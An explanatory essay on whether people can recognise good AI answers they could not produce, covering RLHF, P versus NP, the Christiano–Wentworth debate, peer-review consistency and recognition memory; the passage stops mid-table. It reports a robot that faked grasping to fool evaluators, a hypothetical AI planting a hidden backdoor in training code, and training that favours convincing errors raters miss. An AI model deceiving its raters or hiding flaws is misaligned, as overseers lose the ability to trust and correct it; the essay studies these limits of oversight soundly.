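# When People Can Recognise Good Answers They Could Not Produce, and What This Means for Training AI on Human Preferences

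## What does it mean to recognise a good answer one could not have produced?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. A rater (anyone who judges or compares AI outputs) looks at two answers to the same request and says which is better. Developers collect thousands of these comparisons and use them to train the model towards the kind of answer raters prefer. The method became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and developers of language models still use it. It depends on the assumption that people can recognise a good answer even when they could not have written it.

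In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train machines on tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want but cannot necessarily demonstrate it. In one test, they trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked whichever looked closer to a backflip, without having to demonstrate one or write a formula for it. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again.

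The raters were the researchers themselves, not hired contractors, and they could program a passable backflip. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work, reports that the team also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand. The robot trained with it did flip, but the result was "a lot less elegant". The backflip is therefore evidence that judging was quicker than specifying and led to a better flip. It is weaker evidence that people can judge what they cannot specify at all.

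### How comparisons become a training signal

A model needs feedback on far more attempts than anyone has time to watch. Hopper trained on about 70 hours of simulated experience with one hour of human attention. Researchers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict what the raters would choose, and let it do most of the scoring.

The reward model gives every output a number, r. The difference between two numbers then gives the predicted chance that a rater prefers output A to output B:

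P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring output's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other. They also assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. This treats rater error as noise that averages out over enough comparisons, but the reward model learns any error that always favours the same kind of bad output.

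The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the first model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. In the 2017 experiments, people kept comparing new clips while the robot learned. When the researchers instead used only comparisons from the start of training, one agent playing the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

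*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that became standard for language models. A team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs at a time, over some 33,000 prompts. This is an efficient way to collect comparisons, because a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. OpenAI fitted a reward model to the pairs and ran reinforcement learning against it, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Raters preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so the judgements used to train the reward model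 were themselves somewhat inconsistent.

Developers no longer rely on RLHF alone for post-training, the work that turns a raw language model into a usable one, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it "just one piece" of that work. For mathematics and code, developers often let a program check the answer and reward the model directly. For open-ended tasks they also use rubrics, which split quality into explicit criteria for another model to assess (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026). *JudgmentBench* (2026) names rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists. AI judges now supply some of the preferences, and Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown. The problem with this division of labour is that developers rely on human preference mostly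 where they have no independent way to find out that the human was wrong.

### Why developers ask for comparisons

An alternative is to pay people to write good answers and train the model to imitate them. Developers do this too, usually as the first stage. But Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that imitation training does not distinguish between inventing a fact and picking a different synonym, and that it pushes the model to reproduce careless examples along with careful ones.

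*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of its models, reports that many on the team initially preferred written examples but changed their minds. Annotators write very differently from one another, and a model trained on their examples picks up the worst of the writing and cannot exceed the best. People arguably differ less when they compare two outputs, and the team found reinforcement learning cheap and fast. Most importantly, according to the report, raters can give useful feedback on answers better than any they could write, much as people who cannot paint can still appreciate and criticise a painting. Lambert adds that comparisons, unlike good examples alone, also teach a model which answers to avoid. Some tasks are also difficult or impossible for people to demonstrate, such as the right movements for a robot whose body is nothing like a human one.

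Raters could also score each output, but Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to be consistent when comparing outputs. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback methods, cautions that simple formats carry less information than richer ones such as written comments.

Training on comparisons can produce a model whose summaries people prefer to the examples it started from. Stiennon and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on comparisons, and raters preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. Raters preferred the summaries of a model ten times larger, trained by imitation alone, only 43% of the time. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons, the figure was still about 65% after a correction for summary length. These results don't show that the raters recognised better summaries than they could have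 written, because the references came from Reddit users summing up their own posts, and the experiment did not compare the raters' own summaries with the model's.

### Three different claims

Lambert writes that it is "far easier" for both humans and AI models to tell a good answer from a bad one than to generate a good one. People who appeal to this intuition often mean one of three different claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

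The most modest interpretation is that a person can tell good answers from bad ones more reliably than they could produce a good one. This is the recognition advantage, and it is measured against the same person's ability to produce answers. For example, someone who could never write a decent wedding speech may still be able to tell good speeches from bad ones.

A bolder claim is that a rater can judge what a stronger model produces. This does not follow from the recognition advantage, which only compares the rater's judgement with the rater's own work. A club chess player who fails to find a good move will often see that it is good when a friend points it out. But if the same player is asked which of two moves recommended by grandmasters is better, the answer may be little more than a guess, because the player's judgement is better than their own play but not good enough to compare those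 moves.

A further claim is that a rater can catch the wrong answers that a model makes convincing. This depends less on the average quality of the rater's judgement than on how well it holds up on the hardest cases. Some terms from memory research help to describe this. In a memory experiment, people see a list of words and later say which words were on it. Saying yes to a word that was there is a hit, and saying yes to one that was not is a false alarm. For a rater, a hit is accepting a good answer and a false alarm is accepting a bad one. Psychologists combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity, which expresses how well a person separates good items from bad. A lure is a wrong item that resembles the right one. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) point out that anyone asked to name France's capital will reject "Banana" at once, but that rejecting "London"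 takes some knowledge. Of these two answers, only "London" is a lure. A wrong answer can be a very good lure if it is fluent. Fluency is the ease with which a person reads or processes something and, by extension, the qualities of a text that make it easy to read.

Another OpenAI experiment from 2017 illustrates the difference between these claims. People judged videos of a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp an object. Most people could tell whether a hand was holding an object, but very few could write the control program for a grasp, so the recognition advantage was about as large as it ever gets. Yet the robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping, and OpenAI reports that this tricked the evaluators. The team fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth, a simple remedy that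 depended on someone noticing the trick.

This last ability is the one that matters for oversight, meaning the use of human judgement to keep a model's behaviour acceptable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives 100 wrong answers, 95 clumsy and 5 convincing, and a rater rejects every clumsy one and accepts every convincing one. A false-alarm rate of 5% looks excellent. But if the model is then trained on those verdicts, the clumsy errors tend to disappear because they receive less reward, while the convincing ones receive as much reward as good answers, so nothing in the training removes them. If the trained model makes only ten mistakes in its next hundred answers, all ten may be convincing, and the same rater, no less skilled than before, would accept them all.

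A recognition advantage measured on ordinary errors is therefore weak evidence of a similar advantage on the errors left after training. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues thought the invented facts in their models' summaries were fairly low-risk and easy to spot, but they expected more powerful systems to make subtler and more dangerous mistakes.

### Factual, computational and aesthetic gaps

How far a rater can be fooled depends partly on why judging an answer was easier than producing one. Researchers on language models use the term "generation–verification gap" for the difference between how well a person or model checks answers and how well they produce them, and they measure it in several ways. Davidson and colleagues object that the term covers quite different phenomena, and they distinguish at least three. They devised these categories for language models, so applying them to human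 raters goes slightly beyond their intended use, although two of the three come with human examples.

One gap is between recalling a fact and recognising it. A man who cannot recall his old chemistry teacher's name can pick it at once from a list of five. The same gap appears in models, where it is easy to measure. Davidson and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 for the final scores of professional basketball games from around 2013, and it was right about half the time. When they proposed a score and asked whether it was correct, the model accepted 80% of the true scores and rejected 88% of the false ones. The two results are not directly comparable, because a coin toss would get half of the yes-or-no questions right but almost none of the scores. The main limitation for human raters is that they can recognise a fact in this way only if they have encountered it before. Someone who never knew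 the teacher's name could only judge which names on the list sound likely.

A computational gap exists when a solution takes a long search to find but only a short routine to check. A sudoku may take an evening to solve, while checking a completed grid only requires going through its rows, columns and boxes. The rater need not have seen the solution before, and a lure is unlikely to fool a rater who carries out the check. Davidson and colleagues write that for many such problems, generating a solution is "provably harder" than checking one. That is too strong for the usual examples, because whether problems with easily checked solutions always have easily found ones is the open question of P versus NP.

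The gap can also be aesthetic. A diner who cannot cook can still tell a good soup from a bad one, and Davidson and colleagues mention people who recognise Shakespeare's brilliance without being able to explain it, let alone match it. Aesthetic quality is hard to measure objectively, so it is often unclear what would count as a false alarm. If a rater likes the soup, there may be no further fact about its quality that the rater has missed.

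Most requests to a chatbot do not fall under just one of these headings. Among the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected from OpenAI's customers and contractors, about 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% asked for classification or the answer to a question. But open-ended writing is full of facts and inferences. A short history of a town needs correct dates, a coherent account of causes and readable prose, and the rater judges them all with a single rating. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness to the user during training, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. A rater who does not know the dates and has no time to look them up can still tell which of two histories reads better, and the reward model will learn from that judgement.

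## Is checking an answer easier than finding one, in principle?

People who trust human feedback often appeal to P ≠ NP, the conjecture in computer science that, roughly, some problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find. This is much narrower than the claim that checking is generally easier than finding.

Suppose the manager of a firm with 50 employees wants to find ten who all know one another. There are about 10 billion possible groups of ten, far too many to go through by hand. But if someone hands the manager a list of ten names, there are only 45 pairs to ask about. With 100 employees and a group of 20 to find, the number of possible groups rises to more than 500 billion billion, while the number of pairs to check in a proposed group rises only to 190. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the larger example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends in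 *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. A computer can check a proposed group almost instantly by looking up 44,850 friendships. But to find one, Fortnow writes, "nobody knows a significantly faster algorithm than trying all the groups".

The list of names is a witness, meaning extra information that makes a claim quick to check. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions, such as "Are there ten employees who all know one another?", for which every true "yes" has a witness that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer quickly without a witness. Every question in P is also in NP, because a checker that can solve the problem does not need a witness. P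 ≠ NP is the claim that at least one question in NP is not in P. Tens of thousands of NP problems, including the friendship puzzle, are equivalent, meaning that a quick method for solving any one of them would give quick methods for all. A proof of P ≠ NP would therefore show that none of them has a quick method.

The question was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics and advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. In November, AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI had proved a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns how many additions and multiplications certain formulas require. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes this conjecture as an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP and a "warmup" to it. The proof does not settle the original question.

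Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not show that most problems are easier to check than to solve. By definition, NP contains only questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check, and many problems lie outside it. The conjecture is also about methods that work in every case, including the hardest. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that good tools now solve or approximate many practical cases of supposedly intractable problems, and adds in *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026) that people rarely meet an unsolvable case unless they look for one. A witness also helps only with a "yes" answer. If no ten employees all know one another, there may be no short list that proves it, and the manager may have to rule out the groups one by one.

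Most requests to a chatbot are not questions of this kind. For example, no formula defines the best short history of a town, so it makes little sense to ask how many steps a computer would need to find it. Anyone who wants to apply the principle to such requests needs other evidence.

### Leike's case from everyday life

Jan Leike, who worked with Christiano on the backflip experiment, collected some of that evidence in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. The essay defends OpenAI's plans for alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. The plans included having AI models do alignment research while people evaluated it, which saves effort only if evaluating research is easier than doing it. Leike argues that evaluating is easier than doing in many areas of life.

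Leike starts with formal problems, where most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. Leike doesn't claim that companies judge employees perfectly, but they must be able to do it with much less effort than the employees put into their jobs, or promotions and dismissals would be close to random.

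These examples are subject to a selection effect. A sport that spectators could not follow would not have many spectators, and a company is more likely to delegate work if it can judge the result. The examples show that many tasks are easy to evaluate, but they are a poor guide to how many are hard. Leike also gives a hard case, nutritional supplements, which often lack the benefits or even the ingredients on the label. Buyers would need laboratory equipment to find out, so poor products flood the market. A fluent wrong answer is more like a supplement than a smartphone, because the buyer can use it for months without noticing anything wrong.

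Leike's most detailed evidence comes from peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that writing a paper takes at least 1,000 hours, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. Yet committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject papers. For the highest-rated papers, those chosen for talks or "spotlights", they agreed on acceptance 94% of the time. Leike calls this "an incredibly high agreement rate".

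*The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) reports that two independent committees judged the same 882 papers and disagreed on 203 of them, or 23%. They therefore agreed on 77%, but both committees rejected most papers, and two committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have agreed about 65% of the time. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

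The 94% appears to come from the same experiment, and it is weak evidence that the committees agreed on which papers were best. One committee chose 29 papers for talks or spotlights and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. The committees therefore agreed on just under 95% of all 882 papers, almost always because neither had picked the paper. Random choices would have produced about 94% agreement. Of the papers that either committee recommended as spotlights, the other rejected more than half outright.

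| Decision | Papers judged twice | Committees agreed | Expected by chance | One committee's picks that the other also picked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept, 2014 | 166 | 74% | 63% | 51% |
| Accept, 2021 | 882 | 77% | 65% | 49% |
| Talk or spotlight, 2021 | 882 | 95% | 94% | 11% |

Leike also writes that the reviewers agree much more often than OpenAI's raters, who agree 70–80% of the time, but 77% falls inside that range. Raters choosing between two answers would agree half the time by chance, so the raters' agreement is, if anything, further above chance than the committees'.

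Agreement between reviewers is a poor substitute for correctness. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, point out in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that two committees could agree by choosing the papers with the most references, and both be wrong. They also looked up how often the papers had been cited seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, review scores had no detectable relationship with citations, but among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores did go with more citations. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and poor at identifying good ones. Citations are a rough measure of quality, and the accepted papers probably differed less from one another to begin with, but the pattern is what one would expect if reviewers are less able to tell papers apart when the papers are good.

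More recent work gives similar results. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates that two committees would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, between 2017 and 2025. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) fits a simulation to the first-round ratings for ICLR 2027. In reruns with new simulated reviewers, 47% of the accepted papers were accepted again, compared with 32% if papers were chosen at random. When the simulated reviewers revised their scores after discussion, without any new information about the papers, they agreed more but accepted a worse set of papers.

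Leike is right that a few hours of reading reveals something about months of work. But these results don't show that reviewers can reliably tell which of the better papers are best, or which contain a mistake.

### Where Leike expects the principle to fail

Leike himself lists exceptions. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is yours. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether a block of scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog.

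A further caveat, which matters more for AI, is that an answer designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than an ordinary one. Leike imagines a malicious AI system that writes the code for training another model. It plants a backdoor (a hidden weakness that someone can exploit later) just by controlling the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it, however carefully they read the code.

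Much of the ease of checking software comes from being able to run it, but if code might break out of its test environment, people have to review it first. Leike suggests that rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it. He cites Rice's theorem, by which no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. Particular programs can still be easy to check. As Fortnow observes in *AI and Intro Theory*, people did understand how most well-designed programs worked, or at least how they were supposed to work.

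### Wentworth's halting example

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that the appeal to P versus NP is close to circular. NP consists of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture supports only the claim that checking is easier than finding among problems that are easy to check. He also gives an example in which checking is harder than finding. It is trivial to write a program that eventually halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it halts.

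Several people pointed out in the discussion that followed that this example makes an uneven comparison. The writer can choose the simplest possible program, while the checker has to handle every program. A program that prints one word is as easy to check as it is to write. The example is still relevant to raters, because they have to judge whatever answer the model produces, and training may push the model towards answers that are hard to judge.

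Paul Christiano replied that a person who delegates work can refuse whatever is not clearly good. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receive one that exceeds six inches by a millionth of an inch, you can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts and receives one that might run forever can send it back. Another participant added that checking, in the theory, means checking a proof. The writer in Wentworth's example supplied only a program, but a customer can also insist on an argument that it halts, written simply enough to follow.

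This is good advice when the checker can tell that an answer is doubtful. Following it means setting a stricter criterion and accepting only answers that seem clearly good. The checker will then also reject good answers that are hard to confirm. But a stricter criterion doesn't keep out bad answers that seem clearly good. Wentworth stressed that an adversary would look for programs that seem obviously fine but aren't.

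Christiano answered that such a mistake is easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. Telling whether a large program has a security problem is very hard, but checking a correct report of one is usually easy. If AI systems can help find the flaws, people may only have to confirm them. Christiano had looked at entries from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly when someone explained it.

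The NeurIPS experiment offers a little evidence on this point. Some disagreements arose because one committee found an incorrect proof, or closely related earlier work, that the other had missed. According to Beygelzimer and colleagues, the conference rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of what it considered a fatal flaw. In two other cases, the committees could not agree on whether the flaw was fatal. So pointing out a problem often settles disagreements among experts, but not always. When the organisers later showed committee members the other committee's reviews, members conceded in only 7% of survey responses that the other side had been right. But in nearly half of the responses, they described the paper as a borderline case with no real disagreement, so the low figure doesn't mean they were ignoring proven errors.

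Wentworth's more troubling objection was that if there were flaws people could not recognise even with help, people would mostly fail to notice them. The fact that Christiano had not come across such cases was therefore weak evidence that they are rare. Wentworth offered jury trials as a hint that such flaws might be common, since juries are notoriously unreliable even though lawyers on both sides point out the flaws in each other's arguments. Another participant thought it more likely that juries go wrong for other reasons.

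Christiano accepted that people would not notice an undetectable flaw, but argued that the hypothesis still has testable consequences. If some flaws are impossible to recognise, there should be others that take an hour to recognise, or ten hours, or special training, and researchers can look for those. They can also use areas where the truth eventually comes out. If Alice says a program has a security hole and Bob can't follow her reasoning, she can prove it by breaking in.

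This seems the better way to continue the argument, because it measures visible cases instead of guessing about invisible ones. It works less well outside software. Break-ins can expose security flaws but not errors in a written history of a town, and the harm from bad medical advice may take years to appear. Wentworth later wrote in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that changing only his assumption about how easy it is to verify solutions would bring his views on AI mostly into line with what he takes Christiano's to be.

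### One hole in a program

Christiano and Wentworth were partly discussing different claims. Checking that an answer has a flaw is very different from checking that it has none, even though the two claims sound like opposite answers to one question.

Imagine a website with 40 pages that can display customer invoices. Each page should first check that the invoice belongs to the customer requesting it. Thirty-nine do, but the page for printing old invoices skips this check.

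Someone who claims that the site has a security hole can supply a witness, in this case the steps of logging in as one customer, opening the print page and entering the number of another customer's invoice. A reviewer who follows these steps and sees the other customer's invoice knows within a minute that the claim is true, without needing to understand the other 39 pages.

Now suppose the developer says the site has no hole. No single request could prove this. If one page does have a hole, a reviewer who tests 30 of the 40 pages at random has a one-in-four chance of missing it and seeing only correct behaviour. The odds are worse if the developer put the hole there deliberately, because they would probably choose the page that reviewers are least likely to open. Even testing all 40 pages might not be enough, since a page could reject most improper requests and still accept one with an unusual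 invoice number.

An AI assistant that finds the hole helps a lot, because the reviewer can confirm the problem and have the developer fix it. But as one participant objected to Christiano, repeating this cycle never gives the reviewer a reason to believe that the last flaw is gone. When the assistant finds nothing more, it is in effect claiming that no flaws remain. That claim is some evidence if researchers have tested the assistant on programs with known holes and it found nearly all of them, though it may still miss new kinds of holes. Researchers need experiments to measure how much model-written critiques help people in practice.

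The developer can also make the claim easier to check. If every request for an invoice must pass through one short function that confirms ownership, the reviewer only needs to read that function and check that nothing bypasses it. Asking for a proof works the same way, since the producer has to build something that a reviewer can see is sound. In mathematics, the producer can supply a proof that a computer checks line by line.

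Few chatbot answers come with anything like this. An answer containing 30 factual statements is fully correct only if all 30 are true. Finding one false date gives a rater a solid reason to mark the answer down, but finding no mistakes is much weaker evidence that the answer is correct, because the rater might not have looked in the right place or known enough to recognise a mistake.

### Which tasks are easy to check?

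The AI researcher Jason Wei asks what makes a particular task easy to verify, rather than making a general claim. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, he proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and gives five conditions for verifiability. Everyone should agree on what a good solution is. Checking one should take no more than a few seconds, and it should be possible to check many at once. The result of the check should closely match the solution's real quality, which Wei calls low noise. Finally, solutions should be easy to rank by quality, not just pass or fail.

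Unlike a sudoku, some tasks take about as long to check as to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it. Checking is sometimes harder, as when fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Similarly, proposing a diet takes a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years.

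How easy a task is to check depends on which of its properties matter. In one of his examples, Wei writes that building a site like Instagram takes engineers years, while any layperson can quickly verify that it works properly. A layperson can see whether photographs load, but could not tell whether the site shows private photographs to strangers, as the invoice site did with its invoices. The trouble often comes from properties that people can't see at a glance.

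Preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, anyone can mark a mathematics test, and a good set of test cases can check a program in seconds. Somebody has to write the key or the test cases first, which is worthwhile when there are thousands of answers to the same question. It is harder to justify for a chatbot, whose users may each ask something different.

A reward model meets Wei's conditions on speed, scale and ranking even when human raters are slow. But it cannot make people agree on what a good answer is, and it reproduces the raters' consistent errors, so training can run just as smoothly on tasks that people judge badly.

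All of these arguments assume that the checker carries out the full check. The manager in the friendship puzzle asks about all 45 pairs with equal care. A contractor with 60 answers to compare before the end of a shift might ask about ten pairs and trust the rest, or decide that the ten names look like a group of friends. Complexity theory gives no estimate of how often this happens. The dispute between Wentworth and Christiano depends on similar unknowns, such as how many hidden flaws a person finds in an hour, and how often someone who has missed one feels sure that the answer is sound. Researchers can measure these by giving people answers whose quality is already known. When people do not check, they rely on whether an answer seems right, a kind of judgement that psychologists had studied for decades before it was used to train chatbots.

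## Why do people recognise more than they can recall?

Psychologists usually test memory in one of two ways. In a recall test, people study a list of words and later write down as many as they can. In a recognition test, they either see words one at a time and say which were on the list, or see a word from the list next to a new one and pick the one they studied. Recall requires people to produce the answer, while recognition only requires them to judge it. The difference between the two scores is therefore the closest thing in memory research to the difference between writing a good answer and recognising one.

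People usually recognise far more than they can recall. In *Learning 10,000 Pictures*, Standing (1973) showed ten students 200 photographs for five seconds each, then gave them 40 minutes to describe as many as they could. They described about 52. In 40 tests that each paired an old photograph with a new one, they then picked the old one 94% of the time. Standing estimates from this that they could have recognised about 175 of the 200. Ten other students read 200 words. They recalled about 25 and, by the same method of estimation, could have recognised about 135.

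### Searching and checking

An influential explanation is that recall takes two steps and recognition takes only one. Walter Kintsch proposed a version of it in 1970, and John Anderson and Gordon Bower worked out another in 1972. Suppose you study a list of words that includes "otter". To recall it, you search your memory for candidates, perhaps going from "river" to "fish" to "otter", and then check whether "otter" was on the list. In Anderson and Bower's version, you search by following associations between words, and you check by looking for a stored marker that ties a word to the list. In a recognition test, the experimenter supplies "otter", so you only have to check whether it was on the list.

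On this account, recognition is easier because it skips the search. If the search finds 40% of the words on the list, and the check succeeds for 80% of words, people will recall 32% and recognise 80%. The account also makes the stronger prediction that recall can never beat recognition, because every word a person recalls has already passed the check.

People who are given an answer don't have to search for it, but they are no better at checking whether it is right. When an AI model writes the answers, it has done the searching, and the result depends on how well the rater checks them.

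### Ten thousand pictures

People can be extremely good at recognising pictures. Standing mentions a 1967 experiment in which Roger Shepard showed people 612 pictures and then tested them on pairs of one old and one new picture. They picked the old one 98% of the time. Standing, Conezio and Haber (1970), in *Perception and memory for pictures*, used 2,560 photographs, and people still chose correctly more than 90% of the time up to three days later.

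Standing later tested people's memory for 10,000 pictures. Five students watched 2,000 slides a day for five days. After the last session, they looked at 160 pairs of pictures and wrote down which picture in each pair looked more familiar. They were right 83% of the time.

The new pictures in these pairs came at random from the same large collection of snapshots, so a student might have had to choose between a dog and an aeroplane. Adding more new pictures of this kind reduced accuracy only slightly. In another of Standing's experiments, four people studied 100 pictures for two seconds each, and two days later had to find one old picture in a series of up to 32. They found it among 31 new ones 92% of the time, whereas guessing would have succeeded 3% of the time. The figure for words was 59%.

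### When recall beats recognition

The prediction that recall never beats recognition was wrong. In *When is recall higher than recognition?*, Tulving (1968) had 16 people learn 48 pairs of words until they could recall the whole list twice without a mistake. They then failed to recognise about 10% of the second words when each was shown on its own.

Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson reported a much larger effect in 1973. People studied words in capitals, each next to a weakly related word, such as WATER next to "whisky". Later they saw a different word strongly related to the studied one, such as "lake", and wrote down six words it brought to mind. The studied word was often among the six. They then circled any words they remembered from the list, but they circled only 24% of the studied words they had written. When they then saw the original companions, such as "whisky", they recalled 63%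 of the studied words.

This is hard to explain with the two-step account, because these people had found the word but failed to recognise it when they checked it. Tulving and Thomson proposed that a cue works if a person stored it together with the word. They had already reported evidence for this in *Associative Encoding and Retrieval* (1970), where weakly related cues helped a great deal if people had seen them while studying. Ozubko, Sirianni and colleagues (2021), in *Recallable but not recognizable*, give the example of someone who studies GENERAL in a military context and pictures an army officer. If GENERAL later appears next to "specific", its meaning changes, and the person may not recognise it as the word they studied.

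In a recent experiment, Ozubko and colleagues asked students to produce words from a list of 24 and to say immediately whether each word had been on it. Students who worked without cues failed to recognise 7% of the studied words they produced, compared with 22% for students who had cues. But the cues were strong associates, such as "left" for RIGHT, so some of the words probably came to mind by association rather than from memory of the list.

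People still recognise more than they recall in most experiments, but the exceptions mean that they can see the right answer and fail to use what they know about it. A rater who would say "1755" if asked for the year of the great Lisbon earthquake might similarly fail to notice the mistake when "1765" appears in the middle of a paragraph about Voltaire. This is an extrapolation, since Tulving's participants failed to recognise correct items, whereas this rater accepts an incorrect one.

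### Sensitivity and the criterion

Recognition scores can mislead because they depend partly on how willing people are to say yes. Someone who says yes to every word on the test will get credit for recognising all the words they studied, whether or not they remember them.

In signal detection theory, how well people can tell old words from new ones is separate from how readily they say yes. *Benefits of multinomial processing tree models with discrete and continuous variables* (Gutkin, Suero and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which every word on the test feels familiar to some degree. Old words feel more familiar on average, but a particular new word may feel more familiar than a particular old one. On a graph, the familiarity of old and new words forms two overlapping bell curves. People taking the test can judge only by this feeling, so they set a level of familiarity, called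 a criterion, and say yes to any word above it.

Sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Nobody can observe the curves directly, but researchers can work out the distance from the rates of hits and false alarms:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. The middle of the curve is 50%, so z(50%) is 0, while z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. The same two rates give the position of the criterion:

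c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The value c is measured from the point halfway between the curves. A positive c means the person is strict, and a negative c means they are lenient.

A person choosing between two items needs no criterion, because they can pick whichever feels more familiar. They go wrong when the new item happens to feel more familiar than the old one. Both feelings vary, so the difference between them varies more than either does alone, by a factor of √2. The chance of choosing correctly is therefore:

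P(correct) = Φ(d′/√2)

Φ, the inverse of z, converts a position on the curve back into a percentage. These formulas assume that the two curves are equally wide. The last formula also assumes that the two feelings vary independently, which may not be true of two very similar answers.

Suppose a rater accepts 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. Then d′ is 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.68. Dividing by √2 gives 1.19, and Φ(1.19) is 88%, so when shown a good answer and a bad one, the rater should pick the good one 88% of the time. If the bad answers become more convincing, and the rater accepts half of them but still accepts 80% of the good ones, d′ falls to 0.84 and accuracy at choosing between a good and a bad answer falls to 72%.

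| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Correct between two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary bad answers | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 88% |
| The same answers, stricter rater | 60% | 7.6% | 1.68 | 0.59 | 88% |
| More convincing bad answers | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 | 72% |

The stricter rater accepts far fewer good answers but is just as good at telling good from bad. With the more convincing answers, c is negative even though the rater's standard has not changed. This is because c is measured from the halfway point between good and bad answers, which moved up when the bad answers moved closer to the good ones. The rater still accepts the same share of good answers, so that share alone would not reveal the change.

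Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, criticise research on attention for relying only on hits, the targets that people correctly detect. When people watch a screen for rare targets, they catch fewer as time goes on. Psychologists have often attributed this to falling sensitivity, but people may only have become more reluctant to respond. False alarms help to distinguish the two, because they go up when sensitivity falls and down when people become more reluctant. Similarly, if a company's raters approve fewer good answers late in a shift, the company would have to check how often they approve bad answers too, to find out whether they are getting worse at judging answers or just becoming stricter.

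The criterion can also depend on what people expect. Gutkin and colleagues predict that people will say yes more readily when a larger share of the test words are old, with no change in sensitivity. If raters behave the same way, they may become more lenient as models improve and most of the answers they see are good.

### Allowing for guesses

As with GPT 5.4's answers about basketball scores, raw recall and recognition results are not directly comparable, because guessing helps much more with recognition. When Standing tested people on nonsense syllables, they recalled 6% of them and chose correctly in 62% of pairs. Guessing alone would have been right in about 50% of pairs, so the tenfold difference overstates the advantage of recognition.

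Standing's correction assumes that people either recognise an item or guess at random. Every wrong choice is then a guess, and about as many guesses should be right as wrong. The students chose wrongly in 38% of pairs, so they probably guessed correctly in about another 38%, which leaves 24% in which they really recognised the item. That is about four times what they recalled.

| 200 items studied | Recalled | Correct in pairs | Recognised, after correction |
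| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs | 51.6 | 94% | 175 |
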